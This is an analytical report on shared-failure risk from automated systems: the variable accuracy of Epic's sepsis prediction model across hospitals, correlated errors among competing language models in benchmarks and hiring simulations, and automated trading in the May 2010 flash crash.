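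The model's accuracy also varied a lot between hospitals. Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from 2020 to 2022. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, obtained the figures for each hospital from the study's authors:

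| Hospital | Encounters | Sepsis rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 |
| C | 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| D | 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| F | 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| G | 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| I | 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 |

University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* says that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common. This may be because sepsis is hard to tell apart from the other problems of very sick patients. Sepsis rates alone don't explain the differences in performance, since hospital H had fewer cases than hospital E but a much lower AUROC.

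### The second version

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and a hospital can retrain it on its own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. They ran both versions at each site. AUROCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1 and from 0.82 to 0.92 for version 2, and version 2 did better at every site.

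The comparison may slightly overstate version 2's performance, because only version 2 triggered alerts during the study. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which count as evidence that the patient had sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that recorded sepsis rates stayed close to their historical level, so this effect is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

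The sites still differed after retraining. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. Michigan would miss more cases with Emory's threshold, and Emory would get more false alarms with Michigan's. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, 13% of the patients flagged at Michigan had sepsis, compared with 26% at Oregon Health & Science University.

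Accuracy also varies within a hospital. At Mass General Brigham, a health system in the northeastern US, Dutta and colleagues found that the AUROC for predicting sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance*, a study of another hospital, found that lactate was the only variable consistently associated with sepsis in all nine services it examined.

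How a hospital delivers the alerts also matters. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 at three hospitals near Boston without local retraining. Using each patient's highest score, they found an AUROC of 0.86. This method favours the model, because patients without sepsis tend to have shorter stays and so fewer chances of a false alarm. The AUROC fell to 0.62 when they instead checked each hour whether a recent high score preceded sepsis in the next eight hours. It fell to 0.53 when they simulated muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after the first one, a common remedy for alert fatigue. Muting meant that an early false alarm could block a later, correct alert.

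Hour-by-hour results at other sites were better, at 0.75 or above, but those sites used retrained models and somewhat different methods. Still, two hospitals with identical software could give their doctors very different warnings just by using different mute settings.

Epic told TechTarget that most of the studies Patel and colleagues combined concern Epic's first-generation models (*Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*). That is true, and the newer results support Epic's claim of improvement. But Epic also reported that more than 100 health care organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025.

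### Pooling unlike hospitals

Suppose a tenth hospital wants to know how well version 1 would work there. The simplest approach is to average the nine known results, but what that average means depends on why the results differ.

A fixed-effect model assumes that the software has the same true accuracy everywhere and that the results differ only by chance. A random-effects model lets each hospital have its own true accuracy. The result at hospital i is then:

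yᵢ = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ

Here μ is the average accuracy across hospitals, uᵢ is the real difference between hospital i and that average, and eᵢ is sampling error. The variance of the uᵢ is the between-site variance, B, which statisticians usually write as τ².

The nine AUROCs in the table average 0.653, with a standard deviation of 0.069. Each hospital had tens of thousands of encounters, so sampling error is tiny and nearly all of this spread reflects real differences between hospitals. B is therefore about 0.069², or 0.0048.

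The uncertainty about μ shrinks as more hospitals join the study. With nine hospitals, its standard error is √(B/9), or 0.023, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.60 to 0.71. A new hospital has its own uᵢ as well, so its uncertainty is √(B + B/9), or 0.073. The 95% prediction interval for a new hospital is therefore much wider, about 0.49 to 0.82. (Both intervals use a multiplier of 2.31, which allows for having only nine hospitals.)

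Data from more hospitals would hardly help the tenth hospital. With 1,000 hospitals and the same spread, the confidence interval would extend only about 0.004 either side of the average, but the prediction interval would still run from about 0.52 to 0.79. To find out how well the software works there, the tenth hospital would have to test it on its own patients.

Patel and colleagues combined these nine hospitals with two Michigan studies and found an average of 0.65, with a confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70. They emphasise I², the proportion of the observed variation that reflects real differences, which was 99.7%. I² can be high even when those differences are small. If the real differences between hospitals had a standard deviation of only 0.01, and each hospital's result had a standard error of 0.003, I² would still be about 92%. The prediction interval is more useful to a hospital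 because it gives the likely range in units of accuracy.

The calculation is also limited because it treats the tenth hospital as a random draw from the same population as the other nine, which all belong to one network. With very few sites, the method can give impossible results. Applied to the four AUROCs for version 2, it gives a prediction interval of 0.71 to 1.04, although an AUROC can't exceed 1.

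### The average hospital and the average patient

A random-effects model weights each hospital by 1/(vᵢ + B), where vᵢ is the variance of the hospital's sampling error and B is the variance between hospitals. When B is much larger than vᵢ, the weights are nearly equal, so hospital A counts about as much as hospital I even though A has seven times as many encounters. Nearly equal weights are reasonable for predicting accuracy at a new hospital, but they can badly mislead anyone estimating the total harm.

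Suppose 90 small hospitals have 1,000 patients each, and the software harms 1 patient per 1,000. Ten large hospitals have 20,000 patients each, and there it harms 4 per 1,000. The unweighted average rate is:

(90 × 1 + 10 × 4)/100 = 1.3 per 1,000

This rate predicts 377 harms across all 290,000 patients. The actual total is 890, with 90 in the small hospitals and 800 in the large ones, or 3.07 per 1,000 patients. Random-effects weights would raise the estimated rate only to about 1.5 per 1,000, which would still predict only about half of the harms.

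The error comes from a correlation between size and risk. If N hospitals have nᵢ patients and harm rates rᵢ, then:

total harm = N × (average n × average r + covariance of n and r)

In the example, the first part is 377 and the covariance adds the other 513. If the small hospitals had the higher rate instead, the unweighted average would overestimate the harm, giving 1,073 when the true total would be 560.

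The nine hospitals in the network had this kind of correlation. Hospitals A and B, where version 1 was least accurate and did little better than chance, had 41% of all encounters but 59% of the sepsis cases. Weighting each hospital's AUROC by its number of sepsis cases lowers the average from 0.65 to 0.61.

### Counting the patients

The example assumes that somebody knows how many patients each hospital has and how many of them the software harms. Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 in August 2025, but a count of hospitals doesn't measure how many patients were exposed to the software. In the Mass General Brigham study, the software scored patients in 198,494 encounters without showing the scores to clinicians. The alerts couldn't have helped or harmed those patients, so they should be counted only when testing the software's accuracy.

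Some patients are missing from the accuracy figures too. Epic advises hospitals to disregard version 2's scores in a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet. Wong, Currey and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about 42% of the total. Doctors may recognise many of the excluded cases without help, but a hospital that relied on the 60% figure would overestimate how many cases the alerts catch.

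An even more serious gap is that the four-site study leaves out patients whom nobody diagnosed. It counted someone as having sepsis only if clinicians ordered a culture and gave antibiotics, so a case that both the software and the doctors missed didn't count as a miss. Suppose a hospital records 100 cases and the software flagged 60 of them. If another ten patients had sepsis that neither the software nor the doctors detected, the true sensitivity is 60/110, or 55%, rather than 60%.

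To find such cases, a hospital could ask doctors to review a random sample of records from patients who had no alert and no treatment. The sample would have to be large to detect rare misses. If the doctors found none in 3,000 records, the hospital could rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about one in 1,000. Hospitals in a network could share the reviewing.

Even the number of recorded cases depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same encounters and found 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases. The AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. If one hospital reports missed cases under the broadest definition and another under the narrowest, their totals can't be added together.

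### Changing versions and unlike harms

A total of the harm reported for "the Epic sepsis model" would combine two quite different products. Version 2 can also vary between organisations, since each can train its own model. Patel and colleagues report that Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters for this training. Any record of harm would therefore need to include the version, the training data, the alert threshold and the mute setting. Without them, an investigator couldn't tell whether reported harm fell because the software improved or because a hospital raised its threshold and got fewer alerts.

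The software can also do harm in different ways. A missed case may delay treatment and result in death. A false alarm may lead to unnecessary antibiotics or tests, and staff who see too many may start ignoring correct alerts. Adding these harms together requires judging how much each one matters. The 2021 Michigan study's ratio of seven false alarms to one correct alert would be acceptable if the benefit of catching a case were more than seven times the harm of a false alarm. Intensive care staff with little time to spare might need a higher ratio than an emergency department.

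### Comparison with care without the software

When the software misses a case, it may have contributed to the harm if the doctor relaxed because there was no alert. If the doctor would have missed the case anyway, the software only failed to help. A correct alert may also make no difference. Of the 843 cases that version 1 caught at Michigan, only 183 were patients who hadn't received antibiotics in time.

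The software's effect should be measured against what would have happened to the same patients without it. If, in the earlier example, the small hospitals would have had 2 harms per 1,000 patients without the software and the large ones 3.5, then the software would prevent 90 harms at the small hospitals and cause 100 more at the large ones. Ninety of the 100 hospitals would be safer, and the unweighted average rate would fall from 2.15 to 1.3 per 1,000, but the total number of harms would rise from 880 to 890.

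No study has yet established whether patients do better with Epic's model than without it. Dutta and colleagues found only one study that suggested better outcomes, a before-and-after study by Cull and colleagues in which the odds of a sepsis-related death in hospital fell by 44%. That study identified patients from billing codes. If staff looked harder for sepsis after the alerts began, they may have recorded more mild cases, which would lower the death rate even if treatment didn't improve. The four-site study of version 2 didn't measure the model's effect on deaths.

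### What US rules collect

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes four criteria for the exemption, one of which excludes software that analyses medical images. According to Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), exempt software doesn't have to meet the FDA's device requirements before or after it goes on sale.

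The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption on January 6, 2026, and lawyers and consultants disagree about how this affects urgent alerts. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* notes that the FDA removed its discussion of time-critical decisions and of automation bias (the tendency to trust a computer too readily), and concludes that more software can now escape regulation. But Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* says that several examples in the guidance still treat time-critical software as a device. CITI Program, a research training provider, cites sepsis alerts as an example of software that remains a device. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) also finds no fundamental shift toward deregulation.

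The examples are better evidence than the deletion, so a sepsis alert probably still counts as a device. The FDA has authorised at least one sepsis tool, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, as a device.

If a product is a device, its manufacturer must report deaths and serious injuries that the product may have caused or contributed to, generally within 30 days of learning about them. The manufacturer must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within ten working days.

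These rules work best when someone notices that a device has failed. If an infusion pump delivers ten times the right dose, a nurse can connect the injury to the pump. If a sepsis model gives a sick patient a low score and the patient dies, there is no alarm to investigate, and the death looks like an ordinary death from sepsis. Even a complete set of reports wouldn't be enough to calculate a failure rate, because the reports don't include the number of patients the software scored. The FDA doesn't require these reports for exempt software.

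### Whether to call the total a catastrophe

Dutta and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.7 million adult hospitalisations for sepsis in the US each year. If a sepsis model covered a third of them and caused one additional death per 1,000 cases, about 570 more people would die each year. There is no evidence that Epic's model does this, and it could just as well prevent that many deaths.

Additional deaths caused by the software would also be extremely hard to detect. If 15% of sepsis patients normally die, a trial would need about two million cases with the software and two million without it to have an 80% chance of detecting one additional death per 1,000 patients. Those four million cases are more than two years of sepsis cases for the whole country.

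Local variation makes it less likely that hospitals will all fail at once, but it doesn't by itself reduce the expected number of deaths. If Mass General Brigham makes a mistake when it trains its own model, the mistake stays there. Different thresholds also make it less likely that every hospital will miss the same kind of patient on the same day. A common-cause failure remains possible, though, because Epic still supplies the model's design and its list of inputs.

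The defender might add that hospitals can sometimes detect and correct their own errors. Michigan found the problems with version 1, and Mass General Brigham tested version 2 silently before deciding whether to use it. But the Michigan results came three years after version 1's release, and more than 100 organisations were still using it four years after that. Wong, Currey and colleagues say that hospitals commonly adopt such tools without testing them locally.

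Small hospitals may also have too few sepsis cases to measure the software's accuracy precisely. With 1,000 patients and a sepsis rate of 3%, a hospital has 30 cases. If the software catches 18 of them, the measured sensitivity is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 42% to 78%. With 20,000 patients and the same sepsis rate and measured sensitivity, the interval would run from roughly 56% to 64%.

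California's law wouldn't count 570 such deaths as a catastrophe, since they involve neither a frontier model nor a single incident. The word also fits poorly because hospitals would keep working, and any of them could turn off the alerts and return to ordinary care the same day. The total would be better described as a large public-health harm, which could still justify as much spending on prevention as an accident with the same expected number of deaths.

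Somebody would first have to measure it. Epic is in a good position to help because its software stores the scores and the patients' records, but it also sells the model. An independent body could instead ask each hospital for the number of patients scored, the version and settings in use, and the results of a yearly review of untreated patients.

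## Whether different language models make the same mistakes

An error in the design of Epic's sepsis model can affect every hospital that runs it. Buying from rival companies would help only if their models make different mistakes.

Computer scientists call it an "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy every field if all the farmers plant the same crop. Several researchers now also use it for similar algorithms, so it may apply to the language models of competing companies, depending on how similar they are.

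### A better algorithm that leaves both firms worse off

A monoculture can expose everyone to the same shock at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that it can also do harm without a shock, even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human reviewer or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each choosing its highest-ranked candidate still available.

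Suppose one candidate is outstanding and the others are equally ordinary. A human reviewer recognises her half the time and the algorithm 70% of the time. A reviewer or algorithm that fails to recognise her ranks her last. A firm's chance of hiring her is then:

| | Rival uses a human | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a human | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 52.5% | 35% |

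Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it, and each has a 35% chance of hiring the candidate. If both had kept their human reviewers, each would have had a 37.5% chance, because two people who look separately have a 75% chance that at least one of them recognises her, while the same algorithm run twice still has only a 70% chance. With one human and one algorithm, the chance that at least one recognises her would be 85%, but the firm with the human would gain by switching to the algorithm.

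Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such cases exist for any level of human accuracy, under two conditions. When two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's top candidate must be better on average than its runner-up. A firm that hires second must also do better when its rival used a less accurate ranking. Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model, a standard model in which rankings that put more pairs of candidates in the wrong order are less likely. In another standard model, Plackett–Luce, sharing an algorithm makes no difference.

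The loss can also be tiny. In one of their examples, with three firms and four candidates, the average value of a hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551. In another, the total falls by about 4%. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, later proved that firms that each choose their own source of advice will together get at least half of the best possible total. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not the Jon Kleinberg who co-wrote the 2021 paper.) The proof assumes that no candidate has a negative value and that every source of advice is at least as likely to rank two candidates correctly as incorrectly. Losing half would be a lot, but that is the worst case over all possible markets.

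The human reviewers in this argument are useful because they make mistakes independently of one another. Firms that buy models from different companies get the same benefit only if those models also make mistakes independently.

### How often two models give the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often different models make the same mistakes. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. Leaving out correct answers matters because two good models agree on those anyway.

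When two models both answered a question wrong on the Hugging Face leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% if they had picked wrong options at random. On HELM they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33%. The chance rates differ because most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options and the HELM questions have four. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of the pairs on HELM agreed more often than they would have by chance.

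Some of this agreement arises because one model was built on another. Two of Meta's Llama models related in this way gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. But a Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99.8% of the questions both got wrong, which made up about 22% of all the questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that these two models were related. Buying both would have given a customer almost no diversity.

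Kim and colleagues also used a regression to estimate which features are associated with shared errors. On HELM, two models from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. But when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed about 13.5 points more often, regardless of which companies made them. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy added about 5 points, a shared company 6.6 and a shared base architecture 7.6. So a buyer who picks the best model from each of several companies may get models that make much the same mistakes.

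Shared mistakes weaken the common safeguard of having one model check another's work. In Kim and colleagues' tests, a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. The overrating was often larger for models from the judge's own company.

### Wrong answer keys and tempting options

Two models can also agree on a "wrong" answer because the answer key is wrong. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with four options each, and the key is wrong on 30 of them. Two strong models answer those 30 correctly, so both are marked wrong for the same answer. Both also make real mistakes on another 50 questions. If those mistakes are spread at random over the three wrong options, about 17 will match. The models then give the same answer on about 47 of the 80 questions that both are marked wrong on, or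 58%. Two weaker models that also answer the 30 correctly, but both make random mistakes on another 400 questions, would match on only 38%. Errors in the key could therefore produce high agreement, and more of it between accurate models, even if the models had no weakness in common.

Evidence from questions without answer options suggests that this isn't the main explanation. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates. Errors correlated at 0.59 between different models, compared with 0.91 between repeated answers from one model. An audit found possible mistakes in 5.5% of the answer key, but removing those items changed the average error by only about 5%. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than the rest.

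Models may also make the same mistakes because some wrong options are tempting, just as people fall for a well-written trick answer. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this in a study of 38 models on ten sets of benchmarks. They had each model answer every question five times. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly wrong answers tend to converge, then subtracted the agreement this would produce. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, the typical excess agreement was still about 0.14.

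That correction can overstate or understate how similar models are. It doesn't remove the effect of difficulty, so two models may seem alike just because some questions are hard for everyone. But if all 38 models had the same false belief, the method would treat it as a tempting option and subtract it, even though a mistake that every available model makes is the most worrying kind.

The format of a test can also create patterns in models' errors. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, rotated the answer options for 24 models. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern was a preference for particular letters, whichever answers they labeled. But this pattern depended mostly on one very small model, so letter preferences are unlikely to explain agreement among hundreds of models.

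### Old models and harmless mistakes

The newest models in Kim and colleagues' hiring experiments date from 2024. Tieman and Markou's set includes much newer ones, such as GPT‑5.6, so shared errors haven't disappeared. But it is less clear whether the most accurate models of 2026 still agree more than weaker ones.

Newer models may share fewer mistakes even if they are more likely to give the same answer when both are wrong. Suppose two older models are both wrong on 30% of questions and give the same wrong answer on half of those, while two newer models are both wrong on 5% and give the same wrong answer on 80% of those. The older pair shares a wrong answer on 15% of all questions, and the newer pair on 4%. Adding a second model gives less protection in the newer pair, but there are also fewer errors to protect against.

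A wrong answer in an exam also does no damage. To show a risk of simultaneous harm, researchers would have to test whether models from different companies take the same harmful action in the same situation, with the tools and permissions they have in deployment. Tieman and Markou point out that memory, tools and messages between agents could make such failures either more or less similar, but they did not test any of these.

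Forecasting is somewhat closer to a practical decision. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT‑4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed the correlation. Spiro compares this figure with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters and concludes that the three models are in effect "a single oracle with noise".

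The correlation is weaker evidence of shared mistakes than it looks. Spiro defines a forecaster's error as the stated probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The outcome is the same for everyone, so a surprising event shifts everyone's error in the same direction. Suppose two forecasters assess events that are as unpredictable as coin tosses, and each forecasts 50% plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 20 points. Their errors have a correlation of 0.86, even though they share no false belief. A better sign of a shared mistake is that all three models overestimated the chance that an event would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

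Spiro also looked for signs that human forecasters had picked up the models' errors after ChatGPT's release, and found none. But the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it could easily have missed a modest influence.

### Twenty firms and the same applicants

Kim and colleagues also tested how shared errors might affect job seekers. They had 20 models from five companies rate how well 60 résumés matched 30 job descriptions, 1,800 pairs in all, and rated 450 of the pairs by hand. Measured against the human ratings, the errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. This measure has a milder version of the forecasting problem, because an odd human rating makes both models look wrong in the same direction.

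In their simulated job market, every firm has the same job description, picks one of the 20 models at random, and interviews the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If each firm had chosen a quarter of the applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. The 20 firms therefore left about as many applicants without an interview as five or six firms choosing at random would. The rate was somewhat higher when all the models came from one company, or when each firm used the latest model from one of the five companies.

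Firms that choose at random are a poor baseline, though, because their choices are independent but ignore how qualified the applicants are. If all 20 firms judged the applicants perfectly, they would all interview the same quarter and reject the other 75%. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, the 20% in the simulation includes people whom every firm was right to reject. The number of well-qualified applicants who got no interview would be a better measure of the harm.

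Real applications show a similar pattern on a smaller scale. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, all screened by the company pymetrics. Its algorithms score how applicants play online games and aren't language models. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation for all ten, more than would be expected if the rejections were independent. Most employers had their own version of the algorithm, but the versions used largely the same games, and an applicant's results stayed on file for 330 days.

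For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an earlier experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US companies. The number of applicants rejected everywhere matched what independent decisions would produce. But Kline and colleagues had written the résumés to be about equally attractive, apart from traits such as the applicant's name. Real applicants differ much more, and some are weak candidates wherever they apply, so part of the excess at pymetrics may reflect sound judgements.

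When pymetrics ran 939 of the applicants through 495 of its models, each applicant got a positive recommendation from at least 52. But an applicant would need to apply for about 25 positions to bring the chance of being rejected for all of them below one in 1,000, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

### When a monoculture helps applicants

Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, two of Kim's co-authors, argue that applicants can be better off on average in a monoculture, where all firms rank them the same way. The top applicants then get several offers and can take the job they like best. When firms disagree, the offers are spread over more people and each has less choice. A similar number of people find work either way, because the number of jobs is the same.

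Kim and colleagues tested this with 60 applicants and 30 firms that could each hire one person. Applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better when all the firms used the same model. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of being able to apply to many firms. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to be hired, compared with about seven times as likely when firms chose at random.

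The firms did worst at hiring the strongest applicants when they all used one randomly chosen model, which fits Kleinberg and Raghavan's prediction. They did best with the latest models, even though those made more similar errors than randomly selected models did. In that experiment, the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) agrees that a monoculture need not leave more people without jobs, but warns that it may change who goes without one. A single algorithm is much more likely to be biased against a particular group than 90 separate algorithms are to all share that bias. If the shared algorithm ranks the whole group at the bottom, nobody in the group gets a job.

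The defence depends on the number of places being fixed. A firm that rejects one applicant normally hires another. But a bank that wrongly refuses a loan needn't lend the money to someone else, and a hospital that misses one case of sepsis doesn't catch another in exchange. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* accepts that if every firm hires anyone above a fixed score, independent algorithms do give people a better chance. Most harms that matter for catastrophic risk are like the missed diagnosis, so shared errors make them worse for some people without helping anyone else.

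### What makes models fail together

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) calls the tendency of the same people to get a bad result from every decision-maker "outcome homogenization". It measures this by dividing the observed share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share expected if failures were independent. If two lenders each wrongly reject 10% of good customers, and their errors are independent, 1% of good customers should be rejected by both. If 4% are actually rejected by both, the measure is 4.

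"Picking on the Same Person" predicted that systems with more components in common would be more likely to fail the same people. Simple models trained on credit and census data generally fit this prediction, with more shared failures when they used the same training examples than when they used different examples from the same source. The results for foundation models (large general models that developers adapt to particular tasks) were mixed. In a test on photographs of celebrities, systems built on one shared foundation model failed the same people less often than systems trained from scratch. In a test on text, one method of adaptation left 99.92% of the shared model's parameters unchanged, but the systems' failures overlapped about as much as with a method that changed all of them. Knowing which components systems share is therefore not a reliable way to predict whether they will fail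 in the same cases.

Training data can explain some of these differences. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes errors caused by randomness in training from errors caused by gaps in the data. If random variation in training gives a model a 30% chance of misjudging someone, then three models trained separately on the same data would all misjudge that person only 2.7% of the time. Retraining on the same data doesn't help if it includes nobody like that person.

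If one applicant in 1,000 has an unusual but valid qualification, a random sample of 1,000 past applications has a 37% chance of including nobody with it. Every model trained on a sample that misses them may then reject all such applicants. Reducing the chance of missing them to 1% takes about 4,600 applications. Cohen and colleagues prove that some cases require more data whatever the learning method. Their proof covers simple yes-or-no classifiers, but the same reasoning could apply to language models from rival companies if those models learn from largely the same public text.

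### Counting suppliers

With a correlation of 0.59, as in the numerical estimates, averaging the answers of 30 models is worth only as much as averaging about 1.65 independent ones, by the same variance formula that applies to a fleet. Five models would be worth about 1.5 independent ones at that correlation and about 3.6 at a correlation of 0.1. Both cases involve five suppliers, so the number of suppliers is a poor measure of the protection a customer gets.

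Customers could measure how often two models make the same mistakes. Suppose a hospital has two companies' models check the same 1,000 dangerous prescriptions, and each model misses 100. If their errors are independent, they share about 10 misses, so the second model catches about 90 of the prescriptions the first one missed. If they share 60 misses, the second catches only 40. The hospital needs cases from its own work for this test, because two models that make the same mistakes on exam questions might not do so on prescriptions.

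Tieman and Markou offer a way to shortlist models that takes less work. They compressed models' answers to ordinary open-ended questions to measure how much each pair's texts had in common as sequences of characters, after allowing for how often each character occurred. Pairs with less in common shared fewer errors on the benchmarks. Excess agreement fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the least similar. Comparing the meaning of the answers made almost no difference. The relationship is weak, and nobody has yet shown that choosing models this way makes a system safer.

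Shared errors also make the single-model frame more useful in one respect. If a tester finds that one company's model misreads a certain drug label, testers have good reason to try the same label on rival companies' models. But a developer's safeguard normally protects only its own customers, so the other companies have to learn of the fault before they can fix it in their own models.

The number of suppliers is still a reasonable measure of protection against outages, since one company's servers can fail while another's keep running. Financial supervisors can already see dependence on suppliers in their registers. Supervisors would have to run a test to find out whether banks with different suppliers would turn away the same good customers, sending identical applications to all the models and counting those that every model wrongly rejects.

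## Automated traders in one market

In a financial market, each trade can move the price, and other traders' programs react to the new price. Programs with different owners and strategies can therefore cause damage together even if they don't share a model or make the same mistake. By contrast, two banks can wrongly reject the same customer without affecting each other's decisions.

### The crash of May 6, 2010

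The best-known example, the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, is older than today's language models. That afternoon, US share prices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The SEC, which regulates US securities markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated the crash together. A blog post, *Flash Crash report released* (2010), reproduces the summary of their report.

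Prices had already fallen that day because of the European debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies, so selling it protected the fund against a fall in the shares it owned. The program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. It finished in 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale by the same fund, done partly by hand, had taken more than five hours to reach 75,000 contracts.

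Trading volume doesn't show how many people want to keep what they buy, so a 9% share is less cautious than it sounds. The first buyers were probably high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly and hold little at any time. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. Their resales added to the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

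A simple model shows how this loop works. Let B be the volume per minute unrelated to the fund, and let m be the number of times each contract the fund sells changes hands within a minute. If volume in one minute is V, the fund sells 0.09V contracts in the next, and total volume becomes B + 0.09mV. Volume settles at B/(1 − 0.09m), which is about 1.1B when m = 1 and about 1.8B when m = 5. The fund therefore sells about 65% faster when m = 5 than when m = 1, although no new long-term buyer has arrived. If m is above 11, volume keeps growing.

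In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, and the price fell by 1.7%. Offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $58 million. At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's systems automatically paused trading for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise, even though the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51.

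### Pauses by firms and by the exchange

Trading in individual shares was disrupted for longer. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, had been buying cheap E-minis and selling the corresponding shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. Many of the firms that normally offer to buy and sell shares had programs that paused trading if prices moved too far. Their staff then had to work out whether the data were wrong and whether exchanges might later cancel the trades. Some firms resumed trading but offered worse prices, and a significant number withdrew completely.

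With so few buyers left, some sell orders were filled at "stub quotes", placeholder prices such as one cent that firms post to satisfy a duty to quote and don't expect anyone to accept. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. The exchanges and the industry's self-regulator cancelled all of them after the market closed. Trades under the 60% threshold stood, so someone who sold at 45% of the earlier price kept the loss. Over 98% of the shares sold in those 20 minutes traded within 10% of the 2:40 price, so the extreme trades would barely affect an average.

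Each firm had good reason to pause, since a program that keeps trading on faulty data can ruin its owner. But when many paused at once, they took away the buyers the others needed, much as Waymo's waiting cars blocked one another in the San Francisco blackout.

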